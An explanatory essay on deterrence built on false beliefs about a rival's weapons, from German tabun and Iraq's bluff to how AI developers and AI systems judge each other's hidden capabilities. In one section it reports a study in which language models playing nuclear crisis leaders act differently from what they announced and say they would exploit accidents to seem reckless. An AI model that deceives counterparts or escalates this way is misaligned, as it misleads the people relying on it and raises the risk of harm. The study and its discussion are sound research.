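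If M rises to 12 and the other values stay the same, the harm from retaliation with ordinary gas alone outweighs the gain from the attack. The leader then holds back even if he is sure that the enemy has no nerve agents, so the false belief isn't needed to deter him.

| G | M | N | Belief needed to deter | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 30 | Above 0.17 | A modest doubt about nerve agents |
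| 20 | 6 | 30 | Above 0.58 | A fairly confident belief in them |
| 10 | 12 | 30 | None | Ordinary gas |
| 35 | 6 | 30 | No belief is enough | The size of the gain |

These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, believing that the rival has nerve agents can change the decision only when G lies between M and N. For Germany, M rose as the Allied bomber force grew, so the belief could have affected the decision most in the first half of 1943 and much less afterwards.

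The rule assumes that the enemy is certain to retaliate. If the leader thinks there is only an even chance of retaliation, his expected loss halves. With M at 12, his expected loss from ordinary gas is then 6, which is less than his gain, so he holds back only if he puts the chance that the enemy has nerve agents above 0.44. Doubt about the enemy's will can therefore make the belief in nerve agents matter even where ordinary gas would have been enough to deter him if retaliation were certain. Churchill and Roosevelt reduced that doubt by publicly promising to retaliate.

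### Latent capability as delayed retaliation

A rival that has no nerve agents today may still be able to make them before the war ends. If the chance of this is q, and late retaliation does as much damage as early retaliation, the attacker's chance of eventually facing nerve agents is p + (1 − p)q, which replaces p in the rule.

Two small doubts can together be enough to deter. Suppose a leader sees a one in ten chance that the enemy already has nerve agents and, if it has none, a one in ten chance that it could make and use them in time. Neither chance alone reaches the one in six (about 17 percent) that the first example requires, but together they come to 19 percent. Ambros gave Hitler both arguments in one answer, and each would have strengthened the other.

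A delay in retaliating matters less than it may seem, because even a country that owns a weapon can seldom use it at once. In January 1945 American planners estimated that they would need at least four to six weeks to bring their Pacific bases up to the level authorised for retaliation. By mid-July they had calculated that a month of gas warfare would take 1,139,000 chemical bombs, and they had 248,000 in the area. SIPRI also points out that a country might deliberately delay its retaliation until gas would do the most harm. An attacker who had faced no retaliation for six months therefore could not conclude that none would come.

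Latent capability deters only if a leader expects the war to last long enough for the rival to build the weapon. In May 1943 a German leader could expect the fighting to last long enough for American industry to copy tabun. A leader would have put q near zero if they believed that one blow on the Normandy beaches would force the Allies to make peace, or if they expected to lose within months anyway.

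### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Some governments deliberately create this kind of doubt through strategic ambiguity, which means leaving a rival unsure whether they have a capability, usually by refusing to confirm or deny it or to allow inspection. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), a note on a Columbia University seminar, identifies Israel as the puzzling case. Most observers believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, and a country that wants to deter its enemies would seem to gain by announcing that it has them.

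*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models such cases mathematically. A big power that everyone knows is well armed faces a small power that starts without advanced weapons. The small power can pay to develop them, but the attempt may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who in the model never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

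The small power does not know what kind of leader it faces. A dove does not want to attack. A hawk attacks whether or not the small power has the weapons. An opportunist attacks an unarmed country but leaves an armed one alone, unless he thinks its leader is reckless enough to pass weapons to terrorists.

If inspectors always reveal the truth, the opportunist attacks whenever they find nothing. The small power knows this and always tries to arm. If there are no inspections, the opportunist has to guess. Suppose he would gain 2 by attacking an unarmed small power, but an armed one would inflict 11 in damage, for a net loss of 9. Not attacking an armed small power leaves him 1 worse off, because its weapons might spread. If b is the chance that the small power is armed, he does better by attacking only when 2 − 11b is greater than −b, that is, when b is below 0.2.

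If half of all weapons programmes succeed, the small power has to start one only 40 per cent of the time to keep b at 0.2. The rival's doubt then protects it in every case, including the four out of five in which it has no weapon. The full model also includes a reckless leader and a range of opportunists, but the mechanism, which Baliga and Sjöström call "deterrence by doubt", is the same.

| Who | Effect of refusing inspections |
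|---|---|
| Small power without the weapons | Gains, because some opportunists leave it alone |
| Small power with the weapons | May lose, because some opportunists attack whom proof would have stopped |
| Hawk or dove leading the big power | Gains or is no worse off, since he would not act on the information and wants the small power to arm as seldom as possible |
| Opportunist leading the big power | Gains only if doubt makes the small power much less likely to arm |

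Surprisingly, the big power can benefit from not knowing whether the small power has weapons, but only when the weapons are neither very cheap nor very expensive. If they are very expensive, the small power won't build them even under full inspection, so ambiguity doesn't help. If they are very cheap, it will probably build them anyway.

In the model, a country that does have the weapons might also keep quiet, because showing them could persuade the big power that the country's leader is the reckless kind. Baliga and Sjöström also cite simpler reasons. One view is that Israel's policy of ambiguity deters its enemies without inviting sanctions or an arms race, and a North Korean vice minister told visiting American scientists that ambiguity protected his country from sanctions.

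This kind of doubt needs some basis. In the model, the small power does arm some of the time, and the big power's estimate is right on average. If everyone knew that a country would never build the weapon, the possibility would not deter anyone. Germany's mistake differed from the model because the Allies had no plan to manufacture nerve agents. But they had good chemists, a huge gas industry and secret work on DFP, so an outsider could not have ruled out Allied nerve agents.

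The Allies did not intend to bluff, since they did not know the weapon existed. They kept DFP secret for ordinary military reasons. SIPRI reports that in 1940 and 1941 Churchill avoided publicly threatening to retaliate with gas, in case Germany took the threats for a plan to strike first. For the same reason, he asked in January 1941 that newspapers and the BBC not make a fuss about anti-gas arrangements.

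Unlike a deliberate bluff, an accidental one cannot be leaked, because nobody planned it. Its serious weakness in this case was that the Allies did not know they were benefiting from the German belief, so they could not protect it or notice if it began to fade.

### Why a secret weapon deters nobody

Germany's 12,000 tons of tabun added almost nothing to the Allies' reasons for not attacking it with gas. When the decision rule is applied to the Allies, p is their estimate of the chance that Germany had nerve agents. Most Allied experts put p close to zero, so N had little effect on the calculation.

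Germany did deter the Allies with gas they knew about, and mustard gas is enough to explain the fears that Allied officers later described. Rear-Admiral Sir Anthony Buzzard, who sat on the committee that considered Allied first use in 1943, recalled that it decided against the idea mainly because gas would not have made the bombing of Germany decisive, while German gas on the Normandy beaches would have been decisive. General George Marshall, the American chief of staff, reportedly said in 1947 that the United States did not gas the Japanese mainly because the British feared that Germany would then gas England.

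*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks it, but has not yet told the Americans, so the machine fails to deter the attack that sets it off. Disclosure would not have made Kubrick's machine less effective, but it would weaken many real weapons, because an enemy who learns of them can find a defence.

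The German government had an obvious chance to hint at tabun in May 1942, when Churchill threatened retaliation. It replied that Britain would suffer "a fearful revenge" and that German industry was far better equipped for gas war. In the passage SIPRI quotes, it boasted of its army's detailed preparations and overhauled gas masks but did not mention a new gas. An Allied reader would have taken this as a threat to use more mustard gas.

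A plainer announcement might not have helped. Each side in a dispute knows things about its own strength and intentions that the other cannot observe, which political scientists call private information. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", James Fearon argued that private information can cause wars that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. If both think the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it expects 50 from war and its rival expects 30. Both would then do better than war with any settlement that gives the first country between 50 and 70. But if the rival wrongly thinks its own chance is 70 per cent, it expects 60 from war and will offer no more than 40. The first country still expects 50 from war, so they may fight.

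The first country could try to correct the mistake by describing its strength, but a weak country would make the same claim to get a better settlement, so the rival has little reason to believe either country. The British had already given little weight to a captured German chemist's accurate description of tabun, and they would probably have trusted a German broadcast even less. To be believed, Germany would have had to provide proof, such as a sample, from which Allied chemists would have learned what to make.

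Later research examines when proving that a secret capability exists is worth the loss of secrecy. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it with another and if the enemy may be unable to counter it. Their earlier article gives one example of concealment and one of disclosure. In the 1960s, the United States concealed its ability to track Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of that ability. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviets would have found it slow and expensive to change their procedures.

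Both tests favoured hiding tabun. Germany had no other gas like it in quantity, and the Allies could have responded by issuing a treatment and then copying the weapon. But the second reason would have mattered little to anyone who believed the Allies already had nerve agents, since there was little left to hide. The experts who believed this should have been more willing than others to reveal tabun, and nothing suggests they were. Perhaps they were less sure than they appear in later accounts, or perhaps the army kept the secret out of habit.

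A state can reveal only part of a secret. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how. Holmes (2020), reviewing their later article in *Article Review 145*, also recommends showing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical data. This is harder with a gas, because anyone who saw its effects on an animal would see the narrowed pupils, and the Cambridge chemists knew which compounds caused those.

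Holmes adds that a weapon kept completely secret may work badly because the people who have to use it never practise under realistic conditions. The German army would have had this problem, because it had hidden tabun from most of its own forces. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen lists compensating for battlefield weakness as one reason states reveal secret capabilities in a crisis. Germany was weak on the battlefield in 1944 but still kept its nerve agents secret.

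### Hiding strength on purpose

A strong country may also hide its strength because surprise will help it if war comes. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) begins with China's intervention in Korea in 1950. China wanted to keep American forces away from its border, and a visible army might have stopped them, but China moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea in secret. They marched along mountain roads and hid by day, and officers could shoot any man who broke the rules. In late November American commanders thought they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", and their offensive collapsed under a massive counter-attack. The strategist Thomas Schelling wrote that China had chosen "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence".

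In Slantchev's model, one side knows whether it is strong or weak and makes a demand. Its rival can accept, or refuse and fight, with or without extra preparation. Suppose preparing uses resources worth 10% of what is at stake, and raises the rival's chance of winning by 5 percentage points against a weak opponent and 30 against a strong one. The rival should then prepare only if it thinks the chance of facing a strong opponent is above (10 − 5) ÷ (30 − 5), or one in five. A strong side therefore sometimes makes the modest demand that a weak side would make, accepting worse terms if the talks succeed so that its enemy will be unprepared if they fail.

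In the model, a strong side pretends to be weak less often when its rival could gain more by preparing, because the rival will then prepare on a slighter suspicion. Some preparation against tabun would have been easy, since Allied soldiers already carried masks and doctors could have stocked atropine. A small suspicion should have been enough to prompt this, so a surprise attack with tabun depended on almost complete secrecy.

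No evidence shows that Germany hid tabun as part of such a plan, but the model does explain the flaw in the Allies' reasoning. If strong countries sometimes hide their strength, a country's failure to threaten with a weapon or demonstrate it is poor evidence that the country doesn't have one.

### When a false belief makes the rival arm

A mistaken belief that the rival has a weapon can help the rival, but it can also lead the deceived side to build the weapon. A higher p makes first use less attractive, but it also makes a stockpile for retaliation in kind seem more necessary.

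*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) studies two countries that would both prefer that neither acquired new weapons, although each would rather arm if it expects the other to. Suppose arming costs 2, and being unarmed against an armed rival means a loss of 8. A country should then arm if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above one in four. There is also a small chance that either country is a type that arms whatever the other does. This can be enough to frighten the most nervous countries into arming, which gives slightly less nervous ones a reason to arm, and so on. In this model, an arms race is certain under some conditions, but if the countries that always arm are rare enough, talks can bring the chance of a race close to zero.

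SIPRI's account of 1939 fits this pattern. Germany knew that the Soviet Union could make gas, because it had helped build some of the Soviet factories in the 1920s. It also had correct information that Britain and France were testing chemical weapons in North Africa. SIPRI thinks the two countries were probably only exploring how they might retaliate. But by the end of 1939 each of the main powers suspected its enemies of being ready to start a gas war, though none of them was. They all built up stocks for retaliation, and by 1941 or 1942 those stocks were large enough for first use.

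For nerve agents, the only evidence is SIPRI's unsourced remark that Germany was building its plants in 1940 in the mistaken belief that its enemies had such weapons. If the remark is right, the belief encouraged Germany to produce nerve agents before it could deter Germany from using them, because Germany had no tabun stock in 1940.

Baliga and Sjöström's 2008 model cannot capture this danger. In it, the big power is fully armed from the start, so doubt about the small power's weapons never leads it to build more. Doubt reduces the number of weapons in the model because the small power can bluff instead of paying to arm. If the deceived side can also arm, the total number of weapons may rise.

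A false belief also makes false alarms more dangerous, since a government that expects nerve gas may mistake an accident for a gas attack. Suspicion of gas after the Kassel firestorm had reportedly led Germany to prepare to retaliate. In May 1942 a London newspaper reported that German military commentators had suggested that British phosphorus bombs, which are incendiary weapons, would justify a reply with gas. Early in the German invasion, the Soviet army is said to have barred its chemical units from using even smoke screens, so that Germany could not mistake the smoke for gas or pretend that it was gas.

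### When a bluff invites attack: Iraq before 2003

A country that fears what its rival will later do with a weapon may attack before the danger grows. Such a preventive attack can be provoked even by a weapon that does not exist.

Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. After the American-led invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for such weapons. In its 2004 report, known as the Duelfer report, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stock in 1991, and it found no credible sign that Iraq had made more. The group also judged that Saddam Hussein's main concern was Iran and that he did not want Iran to know how weak he was.

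The Iraqi Perspectives Project, an American military study, used captured documents and interviews with captured officials to examine the war from Saddam's side. Baliga and Sjöström quote a 2006 account by Kevin Woods and colleagues, who worked on the project, which says that Saddam told his inner circle Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but "flatly rejected a suggestion that the regime remove all doubts to the contrary". He thought that removing those doubts would encourage his enemies to attack. Like the German evidence, much of this comes from defeated men answering their captors' questions, but the two American investigations agree on the main point.

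Saddam had more than one enemy. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country in this position, where one adversary would attack if it thought the country was weak and another would attack if it thought the country was developing a strong arsenal. Remaining ambiguous can be the country's best choice, depending on how aggressive the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. Iran and the United States fit these roles fairly well, and the same doubt about Iraq's weapons that worried Iran also alarmed Washington.

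The reckless leader in Baliga and Sjöström's model helps explain why. The big power is normally less willing to attack a country that may be armed. But if it believes the country's leader might give weapons to terrorists, leaving him alone may seem more dangerous than fighting him. Greater suspicion of weapons then makes an attack more likely. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government gave the fear that Iraq might arm terrorists as a reason to act against it.

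Saddam could not easily withdraw the bluff. He let United Nations inspectors return in November 2002, and they found no stocks. But after years of Iraqi obstruction, the American government took this as a sign that he was hiding the weapons well. Full disclosure might not have saved him, because some American officials wanted to remove him for other reasons, but it would have taken away the main public argument for the invasion.

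The German mistake created no such risk for the Allies, because Germany was already at war with them and trying to defeat them by every means it thought worthwhile. The comparable danger would have been a German gas attack intended to strike first, but fear of retaliation with ordinary gas discouraged that.

### When the attacker no longer counts the losses

The decision rule also assumes that the leader wants to avoid N. Some writers whom SIPRI mentions suggest that Hitler no longer did in 1945, once he had decided on victory or destruction. The horror of gas might then have become a reason to order its use. If a leader no longer cares what happens to his own country, an enemy's terrible weapon will not restrain him, whether it is real or imagined.

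### What could have exposed the truth?

Deterrence that rests on a rival's mistaken belief can end as soon as the rival discovers the mistake. The Allies did not know that Germany held a mistaken belief they needed to preserve, and Germany had several ways to learn that they had no nerve agents.

| Possible evidence | What it would have suggested | Why it might not have settled the matter |
|---|---|---|
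| A captured Allied gas officer | No training against a gas that narrows the pupils | His army might not have told him |
| Captured medical kits | No treatment for nerve agents | Germany kept its own troops ignorant too |
| The US Army's bulletin of 1943 on German gas | American officers expected only familiar gases | Armies leave their best secrets out of bulletins |
| A spy at Porton Down | Research on DFP but no nerve agent factory | DFP could look like the start of a weapons programme |
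| An Allied reply to a tabun attack | Mustard gas and phosgene only | Germany would already have started the gas war |

Each of these would have lowered the German estimate, but not necessarily below the threshold. In the earlier example, a belief above one in six deters. Suppose an expert puts the chance of Allied nerve agents at 0.6, or odds of three to two. To get down to one in six, or odds of one to five, he needs evidence that is seven and a half times as likely if the Allies have no nerve agents as if they do. If he starts at 0.9, the evidence has to be 45 times as likely. An empty medical kit would be far too weak, but a list of Allied gas factories from a well-placed spy might be strong enough.

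Even good evidence would only have reduced p to zero. It would not have changed q, because the Allies' ability to copy tabun did not depend on any secret. With p at zero, deterrence in the first example still requires q to be above one in six. It could well have been in 1943, with a long war ahead, but it was not by early 1945.

An attacker who learns that his rival has no nerve agents now, but could have them in a year, also has a reason to attack soon, before he loses his advantage. Baliga and Sjöström raise a similar problem for small powers, which may be less safe during a weapons programme than before or after it. If Germany had learned in the spring of 1944 that the Allies had no nerve agents, those who wanted to use tabun could have argued for using it before the Allies developed their own.

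## How well can rival AI developers and AI systems judge each other's capabilities?

AI developers can judge each other's released models fairly well, but not their unreleased ones. Before a release, outsiders have to work from hints, as German chemists did in 1943, so AI developers could repeat the German mistake of assuming that rivals had matched their discovery. That mistake may be less likely in AI, because rivals often do match a leading laboratory's advances. When OpenAI reported new mathematical results from its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Anthropic and Google had also reported advances in AI mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

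Governments have testing institutes and spies, which developers mostly lack. An AI system in an experiment has only the information about its rival that the experimenter gives it. Evidence about how well one of the three judges its rivals is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

### What tests of released models show

Anyone can pay to use a released model and test it, which nobody could do with tabun. Developers also publish benchmark scores and system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. But the developer chooses most of the tests, and a system card describes only the model it accompanies.

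METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes an expert and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as of May 2026, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. A rival could therefore have trouble telling a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 100-hour horizon.

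Shorter horizons are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but it could not rule out no change or a cut of up to 60 per cent. A published horizon of 10 hours might therefore be 7, or anything between 4 and 10. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) had already warned against caring whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best.

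The same note says that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. A developer who knows how well a rival's model writes software may therefore know very little about its other skills.

### How quickly do followers catch up?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of how soon others can match the leaders. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's combined capability index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

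*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures how far open models lag behind the frontier on computer attacks only, using 70 short tasks and longer attacks against simulated networks. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the network attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more estimates.

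| Source and date | Skill | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer attacks | 6 to 7 months |

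These figures don't clearly show whether the lag is growing. AISI found that the lag for computer attacks was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and then narrowed, but Epoch's later figure comes from different tests. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to get the best performance out of them.

A lag measured during steady progress may not show how long a rival would need to copy a sudden advance. In April 2026 AISI recorded some of its largest jumps to date, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It would not infer from the earlier lag that open models would repeat them. Ambros faced the same difficulty when he told Hitler how soon other countries could copy tabun.

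A follower can also be close on one skill and far behind on another. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at attacking software. The site suggests that the gap may be due to distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If so, general benchmarks could make a developer that relies on distillation look closer to the leaders than it is.

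A model that is months behind the leaders can still do harm. According to Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 developed working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. A government assessing what a rival could do to it needs to know about such capabilities more than it needs to know who is ahead.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

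All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it did not plan to release that model for months. Acharya and Delaney argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that such gaps between internal and public models are increasingly common.

In 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders several glimpses of what its internal models could do in mathematics. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a 1946 conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that this model was unreleased, and adds ten results that came from an internal version of Astra about a month before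 Astra's release.

Outsiders could see from Astra's ten results that it was good at mathematics, but not how good. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000, but not how many other problems it had spent the same amount on and failed to solve. Without that number, outsiders could not tell whether the model had solved ten problems out of twelve or ten out of a thousand. Another observer, thezvi, wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that he could not tell how much better Astra was at mathematics than the best existing models.

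In September OpenAI said that a different internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. It did not say which, and some mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. For several weeks a rival had to decide whether to believe the claim, which was weak evidence on its own because OpenAI gains from looking strong.

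On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by this model, in 372 groups of related results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service. The manuscripts were much better evidence than the September claim, because mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. Many of the proofs also came in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

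A rival could still easily misread these numbers by dividing 372 by 4,000 and concluding that the model solves about 9 per cent of hard problems. One group may contain several discoveries or only one, and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so the model may have solved many others. It may also have solved fewer than the count suggests, since some of the proofs may be wrong. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that by the next day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen, and that only about 42 per cent of the main results had a computer-checkable version.

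The papers also contain little about the model's other abilities, so a rival could only guess whether a model this good at mathematics is equally good at attacking computers, or good at anything else.

Hidden models complicate any estimate of who is ahead. Suppose one developer's released models trail another's by L months. The leader's best internal model is a months ahead of what it has released, and the follower's is b months ahead of its own releases. If both keep up a steady pace, the real gap between their best models is:

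L + a − b

If the leader's public systems are 4 months ahead, and the leader has 1 to 6 months of unreleased progress and the follower 1 to 3, the real gap is between 2 and 9 months. The ranges for unreleased progress are invented, but each real developer knows its own figure and has to guess its rival's. A leader who assumes that the follower has no unreleased progress will think itself safer than it is. A follower who overestimates the leader's unreleased progress makes the same mistake as Germany, which credited the Allies with nerve agents they did not have.

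### What can a rival infer when a laboratory stops publishing?

An AI company's silence is usually weak evidence of a breakthrough, because companies keep profitable methods secret whether or not they are breakthroughs. A company may also stop discussing a project because it has failed.

A rival could infer more from a laboratory's silence if the laboratory had published regularly and then stopped reporting on one subject while continuing with the rest, as physicists did with fission. OpenAI reported mathematical results in February, May, August, September and October 2026. If those reports then stopped, a rival would have some reason to wonder what the newest model could do.

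But there would also be an innocent explanation. On 29 September a group of mathematicians who advise OpenAI asked AI laboratories to stop testing hard mathematical problems on private models, because they feared a "two-tier system" in which laboratories get far ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI complied, it would stop producing such results even though its models' abilities had not changed. A rival who had not heard of the request, or did not believe that OpenAI would follow it, might take the lack of results as a sign of a hidden breakthrough.

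A laboratory can also publish a result without revealing how it got it. The advisers had urged laboratories to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI estimated the computing power but didn't name the model or publish the prompts. It did tell journalists that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. From that detail alone, a competitor can learn that the results don't require an elaborate system of many agents and stop looking for one.

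### Computing power, insiders and spies

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of land and electricity. Its size and the number of chips in it show roughly what a developer could train, but not what the developer has trained, because the same chips can also run existing models for customers. Like the size of the American chemical industry in 1943, computing power is better evidence of the ability to build a weapon than of a finished weapon.

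Estimates of the computing power used to train a particular model can rest on little evidence. A common method is to multiply the number of parameters, the values a model adjusts in training, by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. For GLM-4, a Chinese model released in June 2024, Epoch AI had the developer's figure of 10 trillion tokens but found no official parameter count. It used a speculative and unsourced figure of 200 billion, which gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the model had half as many parameters, the estimate should be half as large. Even an accurate estimate would not show how good the model was, because some developers get more out of the same computing power than others.

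People inside an AI laboratory know more about its models than outsiders do, but they don't know everything. Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying in July 2025 that people at a leading laboratory usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else. Yet the gold-medal mathematics result surprised many researchers at OpenAI. If a rival had hired one of them, or a government had recruited one as a spy, that researcher could have reported in good faith that no such model existed. The Spandau chemist whom the British captured in 1943 probably had similar gaps in his knowledge.

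Stealing a model would reveal its capabilities far better than any informant could, because a government with a copy could test it at leisure, just as Allied chemists could test tabun once they had captured it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes internal models as tempting targets for foreign adversaries and warns that the most capable systems could become invisible to policymakers at home. A government could then know less about its own country's best models than a foreign government that had stolen one.

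Official testers can reduce this ignorance, but only for the models they can test. Rival developers have to rely on what the testers publish, which may also arrive too late.

### How language models judged an opponent in simulated crises

AI systems may increasingly advise people on a rival's capabilities or deal directly with a rival's AI system, so their judgement matters too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

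On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, including how closely its opponent's past actions had matched its words. It then forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Payne scored these options from −95 to 1,000 and used the scores to measure the forecasts, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

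| Model | Average error in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

Payne calls the models generally accurate, but the averages are hard to interpret because the options are unevenly spaced. A formal diplomatic protest and air strikes deep in enemy territory are only 87 points apart, while most neighboring nuclear options are further apart than that. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points, while Gemini overestimated it by 55.

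The worst misjudgements came in games with a deadline. In one, GPT-5.2 had mostly shown restraint for 18 turns. Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack on the next turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real attack, but still forecast another threat. GPT-5.2 chose to prepare a full nuclear strike. In both games, a simulated accident then turned GPT-5.2's move into all-out nuclear war.

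Payne also found cases of what he calls projection, which is similar to mirror-imaging. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but at higher levels of escalation it went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its moves. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control. Payne thinks it was a deliberate strategy, and that GPT-5.2, which tended to act as it had announced, did not consider that an opponent might choose to act differently. That is plausible, but his evidence for a deliberate strategy comes partly from Claude's written reasons, which may not be what produced its choices.

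Some of the assessments that impressed Payne may show less insight than he suggests. He quotes GPT-5.2 describing Gemini's leader as prone to "erratic, dramatic gestures" and dangerously tolerant of risk. Payne's briefing for one side describes the opposing leader in almost the same words, so GPT-5.2 could have written its assessment without learning anything from Gemini's play.

The rules also favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Payne says that in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had more nuclear power than the other models but lost every game against them, because they believed it would not use that power. But under these rules, a player who held back would have lost territory whatever its opponent believed.

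The greatest limit on the comparison with Germany is that the models were told how strong their rival was. Every turn they received figures for both sides' conventional and nuclear forces, so their mistakes were about what the opponent was willing to do, while Germany's was about which weapons the Allies had.

Accidents were the closest thing the game had to a hidden fact. Any move at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going further than the player had chosen, and only that player knew it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. Some models wrote that they would take advantage of an accident because it made them look more reckless than they were, which would make their bluff deliberate, unlike the Allies'.

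Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently. He also notes that the effects of the deadlines cannot be fully separated from those of the stories, because the two varied together. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the results may no longer describe its current models. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models facing a simulated US-China crisis were more aggressive than human experts and could not meaningfully account for differences between opponents.

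*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) tests language models on nuclear proliferation, arms control and escalation. But no published experiment seems to have measured how well they estimate a rival's hidden strength. Researchers could test this by giving each player a secret level of strength, showing the players ambiguous signs of each other's strength, and comparing their estimates with the true levels.

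It could also test for the German mistake directly. The experimenter would tell some players that they had discovered a new weapon, then measure how much this raised their estimates of the chance that their rival had it too. Some increase would be reasonable, so the experimenter would check whether the estimates rose more than the odds set in the game could justify.

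## Should restraint between rival AI systems rest on uncertainty or on disclosure?

Disclosure is usually the better basis for restraint, but it can backfire. In formal models of an AI race, letting rivals see each other's capabilities raises the danger when they are hostile, nearly equal, and believe a small lead will decide who wins. It lowers the danger when one side is far ahead or luck matters a lot. Game theorists have also worked out how two sides could reveal their secrets without either exploiting the other, but their method needs binding promises that no government, company or AI system can yet make.

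The race models describe accidents in which a developer that fears losing skips safety work and its AI then causes a disaster. Restraint in these models means developing AI more slowly for the sake of safety, whereas in bargaining models it means settling a dispute without a fight.

### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

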